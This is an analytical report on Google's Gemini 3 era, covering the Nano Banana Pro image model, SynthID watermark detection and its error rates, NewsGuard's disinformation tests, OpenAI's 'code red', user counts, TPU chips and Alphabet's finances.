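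Earlier image models often garbled words, which made them nearly useless for posters and diagrams. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani show the new model translating the text on drinks cans into French while keeping the design. *Google's latest image model Nano Banana Pro*, from The Decoder, says it appears to be one of the first models whose draft infographics make sense. Google DeepMind admits that the model still renders small text and long paragraphs badly and sometimes confuses left and right.

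A user can supply up to 14 reference images, and the model can keep up to five people recognisable, enough to turn five portraits into one group photo. Images can be about 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 pixels across (1K, 2K and 4K). Google charges developers by the token here too, at $120 per million:

- 1K or 2K image: 1,120 tokens, or 13.4 cents
- 4K image: 2,000 tokens, or 24 cents

A hundred rough drafts cost $3.90 with the original Nano Banana, at 3.9 cents an image, and $13.40 with Nano Banana Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a newer and faster model, costs 6.7 cents for a 1K image.

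### Comparisons with other image models

Google asked people to compare Nano Banana Pro's images with those of four other models and turned their choices into Elo ratings. Nano Banana Pro came first in all 16 categories. The table shows six of them, with the share of comparisons Nano Banana Pro should win against the runner-up if Google used the standard Elo scale.

| Task | Nano Banana Pro | Runner-up | Predicted share of wins |
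|---|---|---|---|
| Editing several characters | 1213 | GPT-Image 1 (OpenAI), 997 | 78% |
| Editing charts | 1209 | GPT-Image 1, 994 | 78% |
| Infographics | 1268 | Original Nano Banana, 1162 | 65% |
| Making an image from text | 1094 | Original Nano Banana, 1037 | 58% |
| Rendering text | 1198 | GPT-Image 1, 1150 | 57% |
| Visual design | 1104 | Original Nano Banana, 1083 | 53% |

Nano Banana Pro's lead is large for complicated edits and modest for ordinary pictures. Google's older model came second in nine of the 16 categories, so Google was already strong in images before November.

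Google chose the prompts and let its new model use Search, which probably helped with factual diagrams. It does not state in the model card whether the raters knew which model had made each image. The result is consistent with outside rankings from Artificial Analysis, which are based on votes between unlabelled images. Nano Banana Pro led the leaderboards for both making and editing images shortly after its release, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*.

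### How SynthID marks an image

Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in every image its AI tools generate. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, scores how likely an image is to contain the mark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image model.

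Google trains the two networks together. In each round, the encoder marks an image *x*, a program applies a random edit τ to both the marked and the unmarked version, and the decoder judges each one. Training minimises the average of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong verdict. The first term punishes the networks when the decoder misses a mark, and the second when it finds one that isn't there. The condition limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image to a small amount ε. A higher limit would make the mark sturdier but easier to see.

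The random edits during training make the mark durable. If a crop or heavy compression destroys a pattern, the penalty rises and the encoder learns a different one. Google tests 30 kinds of edit, including rotations, colour filters and added text.

The mark can also carry a message, for example to show which company's model made the image. The version of SynthID Google offers to partners holds 136 bits. After typical edits, the decoder reads 99.6% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, all 136 would be right only about 57% of the time, so a reliable message has to be shorter, with its contents repeated. Google handles detection separately, so the decoder can recognise a mark even when it can't read the whole message.

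### How often the decoder is wrong

The decoder can find a mark in an unmarked image (a false positive) or fail to find one in a marked image (a missed detection). Google chooses the score above which the decoder reports a mark, and a higher threshold reduces false positives but increases missed detections.

Gowal and colleagues set that threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked images gave a false positive, then tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs.

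| Edits to the marked image | Marks detected | Missed per 10,000 | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Random strength | 99.98% | 2 | 90.62% |
| Harshest strength | 99.72% | 28 | 83.37% |
| Harshest combinations of edits | 98.06% | 194 | 55.96% |

These are excellent results for accidental damage, but they come from Google's own staff, and Google had trained its networks to withstand such edits. The other methods may not have been trained on the same edits.

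Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. An attacker can have another AI model redraw the picture, which may remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID against weak versions of this attack. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low for checking one suspicious picture, but a website that checked 100 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend letting the system abstain when an image's score doesn't clearly match those of known marked or unmarked images. Google has not published the error rates of the check in its app.

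### What a check can show

*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) describes how a user can upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made it. Gemini looks for the SynthID watermark, combines the result with its own reasoning and writes an answer. At launch, the check worked only for images and for questions in English.

A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a dramatic photo is circulating and there is a 50% chance that AI made it. Suppose also that 30% of AI-made pictures carry a SynthID mark, and that the decoder performs as in Google's harshest single-edit test. The two results would change the probability as follows:

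- Mark found: 0.5 × 0.299 / (0.5 × 0.299 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 99.7%
- No mark found: 0.5 × 0.701 / (0.5 × 0.701 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 41%

A missing mark barely changes the odds that a picture is AI-made, because most AI pictures in this example never had one. Someone who takes "no mark found" to mean "real" will often be wrong.

A positive result doesn't prove that the scene is invented, because Google also marks real photographs that people have edited with its AI. A politician embarrassed by a genuine photo could have Gemini change the background and then cite the mark as proof that the photo is fake. Finding the unedited original would expose the trick.

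Results can be unclear because a very simple picture may have too little detail to hold a mark, and a very small edit may not leave a detectable one, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

When Gemini finds no mark and relies on the picture's appearance, its answer deserves much less trust than a detected mark, though it may be worded just as confidently. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial of AI chatbots. In one case, most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window as real.

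### Signed metadata and visible marks

Google also began attaching C2PA metadata to Nano Banana Pro's images in launch week. C2PA is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that Google helps to run. A camera or AI tool adds to the file a record of how the image was made, then signs it cryptographically. The signature depends on both the record and the image, so changing either without the signing key invalidates it.

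C2PA's signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose. Websites often strip it by accident, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. Google designed SynthID to survive a screenshot (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*), but it holds far less information. C2PA can also be used to verify real photographs, while SynthID cannot. Google's Pixel 10 phones add a signed record to every photo taken with the built-in camera app, according to 9to5Google.

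The third mark is a small visible sparkle in the corner of the image. Google kept it for free users and AI Pro subscribers but removed it for AI Ultra subscribers and in AI Studio, its tool for developers, because professionals need images without a visible mark. That is a fair reason, since few advertisers would print a poster with Google's logo on it. But the sparkle is the only one of the three marks that viewers notice without checking, and Google removed it from the images most likely to look professional.

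### Tests of misuse

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how easily people could use Nano Banana Pro for disinformation. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, took 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five each on health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations. They turned each claim into a short prompt, and the model made a convincing image for every claim on the first attempt.

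The images included a fake Russian passport for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a fake CNN report claiming that vaccines cause autism. In three cases, the model added persuasive details that were not in the prompt. For a false story about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it put the chief executive's real name on an invented social media post.

The model accepted all 30 prompts, which is enough to show that it rarely refused this kind of request. A model that refused 10% of such requests would accept 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. The test does not show whether Google's model was worse than its rivals, because Chomnalez and Rubinson did not give them the same prompts. They note that OpenAI says its Sora video generator blocks living public figures who have not consented, and that Midjourney refused to draw Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Nano Banana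 Pro depicted public figures in all nine prompts that involved them. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) also reports few safeguards on the use of real people's likenesses.

Google asked NewsGuard for the images but did not comment on them. Its general policy forbids using its AI to deceive people about elections or health, but the model card's safety policies, which cover what the model itself should refuse to produce, do not mention political falsehoods. They do prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, and the fake vaccine report comes close to that. Google DeepMind lists the kinds of safety tests it ran on the image model but gives no results.

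One argument against refusing all such prompts is that a satirist or a teacher might want the same picture for an honest purpose. Google relies more on marking images than on blocking them. Chomnalez and Rubinson found the visible sparkle easy to crop out. The invisible mark should survive cropping, but it only helps viewers who think to check for it.

### Wider use in 2026

Google later extended the check to videos of up to 90 seconds. Google says Gemini checks the sound and picture separately, so its results can show, for example, that only ten seconds of the audio contain a mark. In 2026, Google added checks to Search and Chrome.

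On 7 October 2026, Google opened SynthID Detector, a free website that checks images, video and audio, to the public. Until then, only journalists, researchers and other media professionals could use it. Google had by then marked more than 180 billion images and videos, up from 20 billion items in November 2025, and its tools were handling over a million checks a day (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). That increase averages roughly 500 million new items a day, or about 500 for every check.

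Other companies have started to use SynthID. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026. The detector also covers Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google said support for Apple would come "soon". OpenAI had announced invisible watermarks for its images some years earlier but had not released them by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues. OpenAI's decision to use a competitor's system is better evidence of SynthID's quality than Google's own test scores, and it suggests Google was ahead of OpenAI in watermarking.

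Wider adoption also makes a negative result more useful. If 80% of AI-made pictures carried the mark instead of 30%, finding no mark would lower the probability in the earlier example from 50% to 17%. But the share is probably lower among deliberate fakes, because people who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark.

Meta still has its own checker for images made by its model. In July 2026, Reuters found that the checker missed some of those images after cropping, one of the simplest edits a watermark has to survive.

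## Why people said Google had overtaken OpenAI

Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's best model on Artificial Analysis's index by three points for a little over three weeks. That lead was too small to explain how sharply opinion turned. People also pointed to two leaked OpenAI memos, the growth of the Gemini app and the rising share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Several of these signs appeared before Gemini 3 came out.

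### A warning before the launch

Two days after the launch, The Information reported that Altman had told his researchers in a memo to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds" because of Google's progress. Altman sent the memo in October, before Gemini 3 launched, according to the Australian Computer Society and a bilingual repost of the original article, *OpenAI首席执行官警告谷歌复兴带来的‘逆风阻力’* (帕拉佐洛, 2025). Goldman dated it to late November, probably by mistake. Altman was responding to what OpenAI's researchers had heard about a new Google model, since nobody had yet published scores or reviews.

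The rumours concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to The Decoder, Altman praised Google's recent work on pretraining, where OpenAI had reportedly struggled. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) mentions further rumours that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to improve on its earlier models. If that was true, Google had a method that OpenAI could not yet match, which would be a more serious problem for OpenAI than a three-point gap on an index.

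Altman wrote in the memo that OpenAI was "catching up fast", conceding that it was behind, at least in pretraining. He knew OpenAI's unreleased models and had no reason to flatter Google, so the memo is good evidence of Google's lead, though a chief executive may exaggerate a threat to motivate staff. He did not concede that OpenAI was behind in users. He wrote that "ChatGPT is AI to most people" and that he expected this to continue. OpenAI declined to comment.

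### Praise for Gemini 3

After the launch, Altman publicly congratulated Google on "a great model". Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM", which puts it among the best models but not necessarily first. On 23 November, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years, had just spent two hours with Gemini 3 and was "not going back". Two hours is a short trial, but Benioff had no obvious commercial motive, since Salesforce had expanded its partnership with OpenAI only a month earlier (Smith, 2025, *‘I’m not going back’*).

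Most analysts and critics said only that Google had caught up. Thomas Husson of the research company Forrester thought Google was "back in the game" (Bergen and Purnell, 2025, *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on Google’s Gemini 3* that Google had caught up and that OpenAI had "basically squandered" its technical lead.

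The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton went further in December, saying that Google was "beginning to overtake" OpenAI and would probably win (Business Insider, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI*). He cited Google's chips, researchers, data and data centres, so this was more a forecast based on resources than a judgement of Gemini 3. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, and the company was about to announce a gift of 10 million Canadian dollars towards a university chair in his name.

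### The code red

On Monday 1 December, Altman sent a second memo, declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported it the next day. The Journal had seen the memo, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*), and unnamed people familiar with the memo confirmed it to Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). OpenAI executives later confirmed the code red by discussing it openly.

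Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. To free up staff, OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, an assistant that would send users personalised content each morning. These projects were delayed, not cancelled, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

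Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. That model, GPT-5.2, beat Gemini 3 Pro on some benchmarks but only tied with it on Artificial Analysis's index.

*Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) describes a code red as the highest of OpenAI's three alert levels. But OpenAI had called earlier ones over the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, and ChatGPT had kept its lead in users after both. The alert therefore shows that OpenAI saw a serious threat, but it was not an admission of defeat. Even an alarmed former OpenAI researcher spoke of Google pulling ahead as a possibility, discussing with Kahn and colleagues what would happen "if Google overtakes OpenAI in raw performance".

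The postponements are stronger evidence that OpenAI was worried than the name of the alert is, because they cost the company money it needed. It had been counting on advertising and online shopping to help it break even by 2030.

Google was probably the main worry, but OpenAI had others. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) lists $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, lawsuits from families of people who received bad advice from ChatGPT in a crisis, and the poor reception of GPT-5. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.5 a week before the memo.

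OpenAI presented the code red as a way to concentrate its efforts. According to Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said at a conference that the company wanted to improve particular areas faster. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its release date was not directly connected to the code red. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company wanted to make the product "even more intuitive and personal". None of the three said in these replies whether Google had the better model. An employee who worked on ChatGPT acknowledged that Gemini 3 was good but did not expect many developers to switch to Google.

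### How many people used each chatbot

Alphabet reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in October 2025, up 44% from 450 million in July. The Daily Upside wrote that Gemini was "fast approaching" ChatGPT's 800 million, but ChatGPT's figure counted weekly users, and a monthly count also includes people who opened the app only once that month.

Suppose 100 people use an app during a four-week month. Forty of them use it every week, and the other 60 use it in only one week, with 15 of them in each week. The app then has 100 monthly users but 55 weekly users.

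Gemini's 650 million monthly users could mean anything from about 163 million a week, if each person used it in only one week of the month, to 650 million, if everyone used it every week. If half of them used it in a typical week, ChatGPT's weekly audience of 800 million was about two and a half times as large. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been at least as high as its weekly one, so ChatGPT led on both measures.

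Gemini 3 came out too late to explain the rise to 650 million. The original Nano Banana image generator, released in August, may have contributed.

Outside estimates also put ChatGPT ahead. Kahn and colleagues cite preliminary November figures from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, of 5.844 billion visits to ChatGPT's website and 1.351 billion to Gemini's. Gemini's visits had risen 14.3% from October, while ChatGPT's had fallen about 3%, from about 6 billion. But November is a day shorter than October, so ChatGPT's daily visits may not have fallen. Gemini's visits did grow, though Gemini 3 was available for only the last 13 days of the month.

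Website visits leave out the mobile apps. Bergen and Purnell cite the research firm Sensor Tower, which estimated that Gemini was downloaded 73 million times in October and ChatGPT 93 million times. This gap is much narrower than the one in website visits, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since many people install an app and rarely open it.

Among business customers, Anthropic rather than Google may have overtaken OpenAI. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of the business market at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. OpenAI disputed the figures because Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and pointed to its more than one million business customers. Menlo's investment is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's lead, but it gives Menlo no obvious motive to rank OpenAI above Google.

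### Alphabet's shares and OpenAI's backers

Alphabet's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion between mid-October and 25 November. Its shares rose by about 65% over the whole of 2025, their sharpest rally since 2009, according to Wealth Professional's *Mag 7 member’s AI win pushes it into US$4 trillion club*.

The trillion-dollar rise began a month before Gemini 3 came out, and investors had several other reasons to buy. Warren Buffett had taken a $4.9 billion stake, Google had avoided a break-up in a US antitrust case, and its cloud revenue was growing by 34% a year. On 24 November, The Information also reported that Meta might use Google's AI chips. To isolate the effect of Gemini 3, we would have to compare Alphabet's shares with the rest of the market right after the launch, rather than look at their total rise over five weeks.

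OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, so investors who doubted it sold shares in its partners. SoftBank, one of its biggest backers, fell to a two-month low on 25 November on worries about competition from Gemini. That fall is better evidence than Alphabet's rise, because Buffett's stake and the antitrust case can't explain it. But investors were also asking whether OpenAI could pay for all the deals it had signed. One analyst told Fortune (2025) that the timing of OpenAI's revenue growth was uncertain and that every improvement by a competitor added to the risk.

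### Apple's choice of Gemini

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next AI models on Gemini, including those for a new version of Siri. According to their joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Dan Ives called the deal a "major validation moment for Google".

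Alphabet's shares rose by as much as 1.7% that day, and its value briefly reached $4 trillion, according to Pakistan Today's *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026). A 1.7% rise is worth about $67 billion. Apple would reportedly pay around $1 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*, though the companies did not disclose the terms. If the deal caused the rise, investors must have valued it for more than the fee, perhaps as an endorsement or a source of later business.

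Apple was choosing a supplier for one of its own products, so its decision is better evidence of the quality of Google's AI than a social media post. It is weaker evidence about Gemini 3 in particular, because the companies were reportedly in talks before that model's release. Bloomberg reported the talks in August 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI*. Google's main model was then still Gemini 2.5 Pro. News of the partnership first came out in November, according to Android Authority's *Apple confirms* (2026).

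Apple may also have had reasons it didn't give in the statement. It already had a long business relationship with Google, and price may have mattered. OpenAI was becoming a competitor, having hired Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive, to work on a device that Altman hoped would replace the smartphone. But Google sells phones too, so rivalry alone can't explain the choice.

The agreement also gave Google less than some early reports implied. AppleInsider objected to the idea that Apple was giving up its own Siri for Gemini. Apple's AI features would still run on Apple's devices and servers, and ChatGPT was already an option on the iPhone under a separate agreement.

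### Models, users and money in 2026

The claim that Google had overtaken OpenAI was most accurate for models, though Google never held the sole lead on Artificial Analysis's index for long.

Gemini had not overtaken ChatGPT in users in 2025, and it probably still had not in the summer of 2026. The Gemini figures below come from Google, and the later ChatGPT figures from OpenAI, as 赵 reports in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*.

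| Date | Gemini app, monthly users | ChatGPT, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 650 million | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 750 million | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 1 billion |

ChatGPT was ahead on all three dates, since its monthly total can't be smaller than its weekly one. But Gemini grew faster, by 27% between February and July compared with 11% for ChatGPT, and passed 1 billion monthly users in August.

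Gemini 3 doesn't clearly explain this growth. The app gained 200 million monthly users between July and October 2025 but only about 100 million between October and February, the period that included the launch. The new model may have had more effect on how much each person used the app. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet reported "significantly higher engagement per user" since Gemini 3 but gave no figure.

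Some comparisons made Gemini's user numbers look closer to ChatGPT's than they were. IT之家's *紧追ChatGPT，谷歌Gemini应用已拥有9.5亿月活跃用户* (2026) cites a Sensor Tower estimate that ChatGPT had about 1 billion monthly users in July, which would put Gemini, with 950 million, only 5% behind. But OpenAI reported 1 billion weekly users that month. Both figures can be right only if nearly every ChatGPT user came back every week, so the Sensor Tower estimate is probably too low.

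In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had more than 1 billion monthly users. A share below 50% does not by itself mean that ChatGPT had lost its lead or that its audience had shrunk.

Gemini also had a distribution advantage over ChatGPT. Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and Search and has been replacing Google Assistant with it, so many people got it by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Only about a tenth of Gemini's users were on iPhones and iPads. Google has not explained how it defines a monthly user or said how many people pay.

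However, default placement is not the whole explanation. Gemini's daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). Monthly users roughly doubled over the same period, so a larger share of monthly users opened the app on any given day.

Google had never been behind OpenAI financially. In 2025, Alphabet had its first quarter with $100 billion in revenue (Pichai, 2025). OpenAI expected $13 billion for the whole year, an amount Alphabet took in about every 12 days. What changed was how much investors feared that chatbots would damage Google's search business.

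Later results supported the more optimistic investors. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and by 17% in the second (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter, but Gemini was only part of the reason. Google also rents servers to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it earns money from their growth too.

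## What the release showed about Google's advantages of scale

Hinton pointed to Google's resources when he predicted that it would probably win, and many people explained Gemini 3's success the same way. Google designs its own AI chips, earns large profits, has billions of users and holds a huge amount of data.

Google had these advantages before Gemini 3, however. It had also trained its earlier Gemini models on its own chips, including models that trailed OpenAI's. The advantages therefore can't by themselves explain why Google moved ahead in November 2025. They would explain more if they had recently grown, or if companies without them could not match Gemini 3.

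### How Google's chips work

Most AI companies rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. A GPU contains thousands of small processors that can run many kinds of program. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are more specialised and mainly do the multiplication and addition that take up most of a neural network's computing time. Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *w* and adds up the results:

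*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A TPU does this with a grid of simple circuits, each wired directly to its neighbours. Each circuit multiplies a weight by an input, adds the running total from one neighbour and passes the new total to the next. With weights of 2 and 3 and inputs of 4 and 5, the first circuit passes on 8 and the second passes on 23. The running total doesn't have to go back to memory at each step, which saves time and energy. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the third version of the TPU had two grids of 128 by 128 circuits on a single processor, enough for 32,768 multiplications at once.

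This design gives up flexibility. The grid is efficient only at multiplying matrices and can't render graphics or run a spreadsheet, as ByteByteGo's *How Google’s Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?* points out. Nvidia has added special circuits for matrix multiplication to its GPUs, so the two kinds of chip are more alike than they once were.

A leading model is too big to train on one chip, so Google links many TPUs into a cluster called a pod. The chips in a pod divide up the model and the training data, and must constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Google built its own network to prevent this. Its pods grew from 256 chips in the second version of the TPU to 4,096 in the fourth, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*.

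Owning its chip design can lower Google's costs because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and the seller keeps 70% of the price as gross profit, the buyer pays about $33,000. Google's saving is smaller than this example suggests, since it still has to pay engineers, manufacturing partners, builders and electricity companies.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood, Google's newest TPU in late 2025, costs Google about 44% less per chip to own and run than a comparable Nvidia system, according to The Decoder. The two have nearly the same theoretical computing power. At that saving, Google could own and run about 1.8 times as many chips for the same money. In 2026, SemiAnalysis published what it called the first outside test of Ironwood, which found at best 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. The test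 covered running finished models, not training them.

Gemini 3 Pro shows that a company can train a frontier model without Nvidia's chips, but not that Google's TPUs made the model better or cheaper. Google has not disclosed how many chips it used or what the training cost. In the model card, Google DeepMind says that TPUs can train models considerably faster than CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Nobody trains a leading model on CPUs, so the comparison doesn't show how Google stands against companies that use Nvidia's chips.

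### Chips for competitors

Google also rents and sells TPUs to other companies, which makes them less of an exclusive advantage. On 23 October 2025, less than four weeks before the launch of Gemini 3, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs to train and run Claude. Anthropic said the expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars and expected it to provide well over a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026.

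Anthropic, one of Google's closest competitors, already depended partly on Google's TPUs. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both ran mostly on TPUs and Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

A month after the Anthropic deal, Meta was reportedly in talks to spend billions of dollars on TPUs, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Meta planned to rent them first and start buying them in 2027. Google had previously rented out TPUs only through its cloud service, and putting them in customers' own data centres would make it compete more directly with Nvidia.

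Nvidia's shares fell by more than 2.5% on the news, according to Fortune (2025). On 25 November the company said publicly that it was "delighted by Google's success" and still supplied Google, but that its own technology was a generation ahead and the only platform that runs every AI model. The point about flexibility is fair, but flexibility matters less to Google, which can design its models and chips for each other, than to a company that runs many kinds of software. Nvidia's claim to be a generation ahead is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's finding that Ironwood nearly matched Nvidia's chips in theoretical computing power.

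The Decoder reports that the mere existence of Google's chips had saved OpenAI about 30% on Nvidia's, presumably because Nvidia had to offer better terms to a customer with an alternative.

By late 2026, TPUs were a large business for Google. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google is selling more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic rents. The contracts are long-term, and SemiAnalysis criticises Google for giving up computing power that Google DeepMind will not get back. Anthropic spreads its own risk by using several kinds of chip. It wrote in 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs.

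Google's chips give it a cost advantage over Anthropic, which can use the same hardware but pays a markup. Google also earns money from the chips when Claude does well, which helps Alphabet's shareholders more than it helps Gemini.

### Money

In the third quarter of 2025, just before the launch of Gemini 3, Alphabet generated $48.4 billion in cash from its businesses and spent $24.0 billion of it on capital investment, mostly data centres, servers and chips. OpenAI, by contrast, depended on investors for much of the money it spent.

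That dependence was less of a handicap while investors were willing to fund OpenAI. The company was valued at $500 billion, according to Oreskovic. Selling new shares worth a tenth of that would raise $50 billion, about as much cash as Alphabet's businesses generated in a quarter. But investors can change their minds quickly, while Alphabet's income from search advertising is steadier.

Alphabet then increased its spending so fast that it ran short of cash too. The table compares the first nine months of each year, using figures from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The 2025 spending figure is partly calculated from growth rates in that article.

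| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $112.3 billion | $127.1 billion |
| Capital spending | About $63.6 billion | $132.0 billion |
| Free cash flow (the difference) | About $48.7 billion | −$4.8 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at −$5.9 billion, and fell to −$9.1 billion in the third. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company raised $84.8 billion by selling shares to pay for its data centres, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter, it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold another $12.4 billion in shares. CBINEWS reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose about 479% in a year. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027.

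The contrast with OpenAI had therefore narrowed but not disappeared. Both companies were now using outside money to expand, but Alphabet still made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, so it could stop needing investors by building less. The analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, called it "a ‘how do we pay for it’ problem not a ‘nobody wants it’ problem". Investors were more worried, and the shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading that day.

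Not all of this spending supports Gemini, because the data centres also run Search and YouTube and serve cloud customers, including Google's competitors. Capital spending is also hard to compare with the figures AI laboratories report, because they rent much of their computing power. As a rough comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of Alphabet's capital spending, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's computing spending was growing threefold a year, while Alphabet's capital spending had slightly more than doubled.

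If those rates continue, Google's financial advantage will shrink. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discusses a stronger forecast, that Anthropic and OpenAI could control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. The forecast contradicts the usual assumption that the richest company will have the most computing power for AI.

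Google's record also shows that money doesn't reliably buy the best model, though it may help a company survive a bad year. In early September 2026, when Alphabet's capital spending was more than double that of a year earlier, Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. However, new data centres take time to build and fill, and Google was back in first place by late October.

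### Distribution and competition law

Google showed its reach by adding Gemini 3 to Search on the day the model was released, although only some paying subscribers could use it there at first. A start-up with an equally good model would have had to find users first. Distribution could help Google benefit from a good model, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 scored well on benchmarks.

A US antitrust case gives an idea of what distribution is worth. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. Google spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021.

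In September 2025, eleven weeks before the launch of Gemini 3, Mehta ruled that Google did not have to sell its Chrome browser and could keep paying for default placement. But he ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, and he banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. A phone maker can therefore take money from Google to feature Gemini and still offer ChatGPT.

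The ruling mainly restricts Google's contracts with other companies, and Google can still build Gemini into its own products. That left most of its distribution advantage intact when Gemini 3 came out. Since then, the pressure has come from Europe, where the British order on AI Overviews and the European Commission's investigation concern how Google uses publishers' pages.

Google also has more to lose than a start-up if AI changes how people look for information. Growth in search revenue slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, below the 15% analysts had expected. Gerut quotes one investor's fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise", but CBINEWS reports Pichai's view that AI had produced the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Both could be right if people search more often but each search earns less.

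### Data

Google DeepMind lists user data, including people's interactions with the model, among the training sources for Gemini 3 Pro. It separately lists data that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business, or gets directly from its workforce.

The list shows that Google used some data that competitors could not get, but not how much or whether it helped. Google DeepMind doesn't name the products the data came from, so readers can't tell whether it included emails, search histories or YouTube videos.

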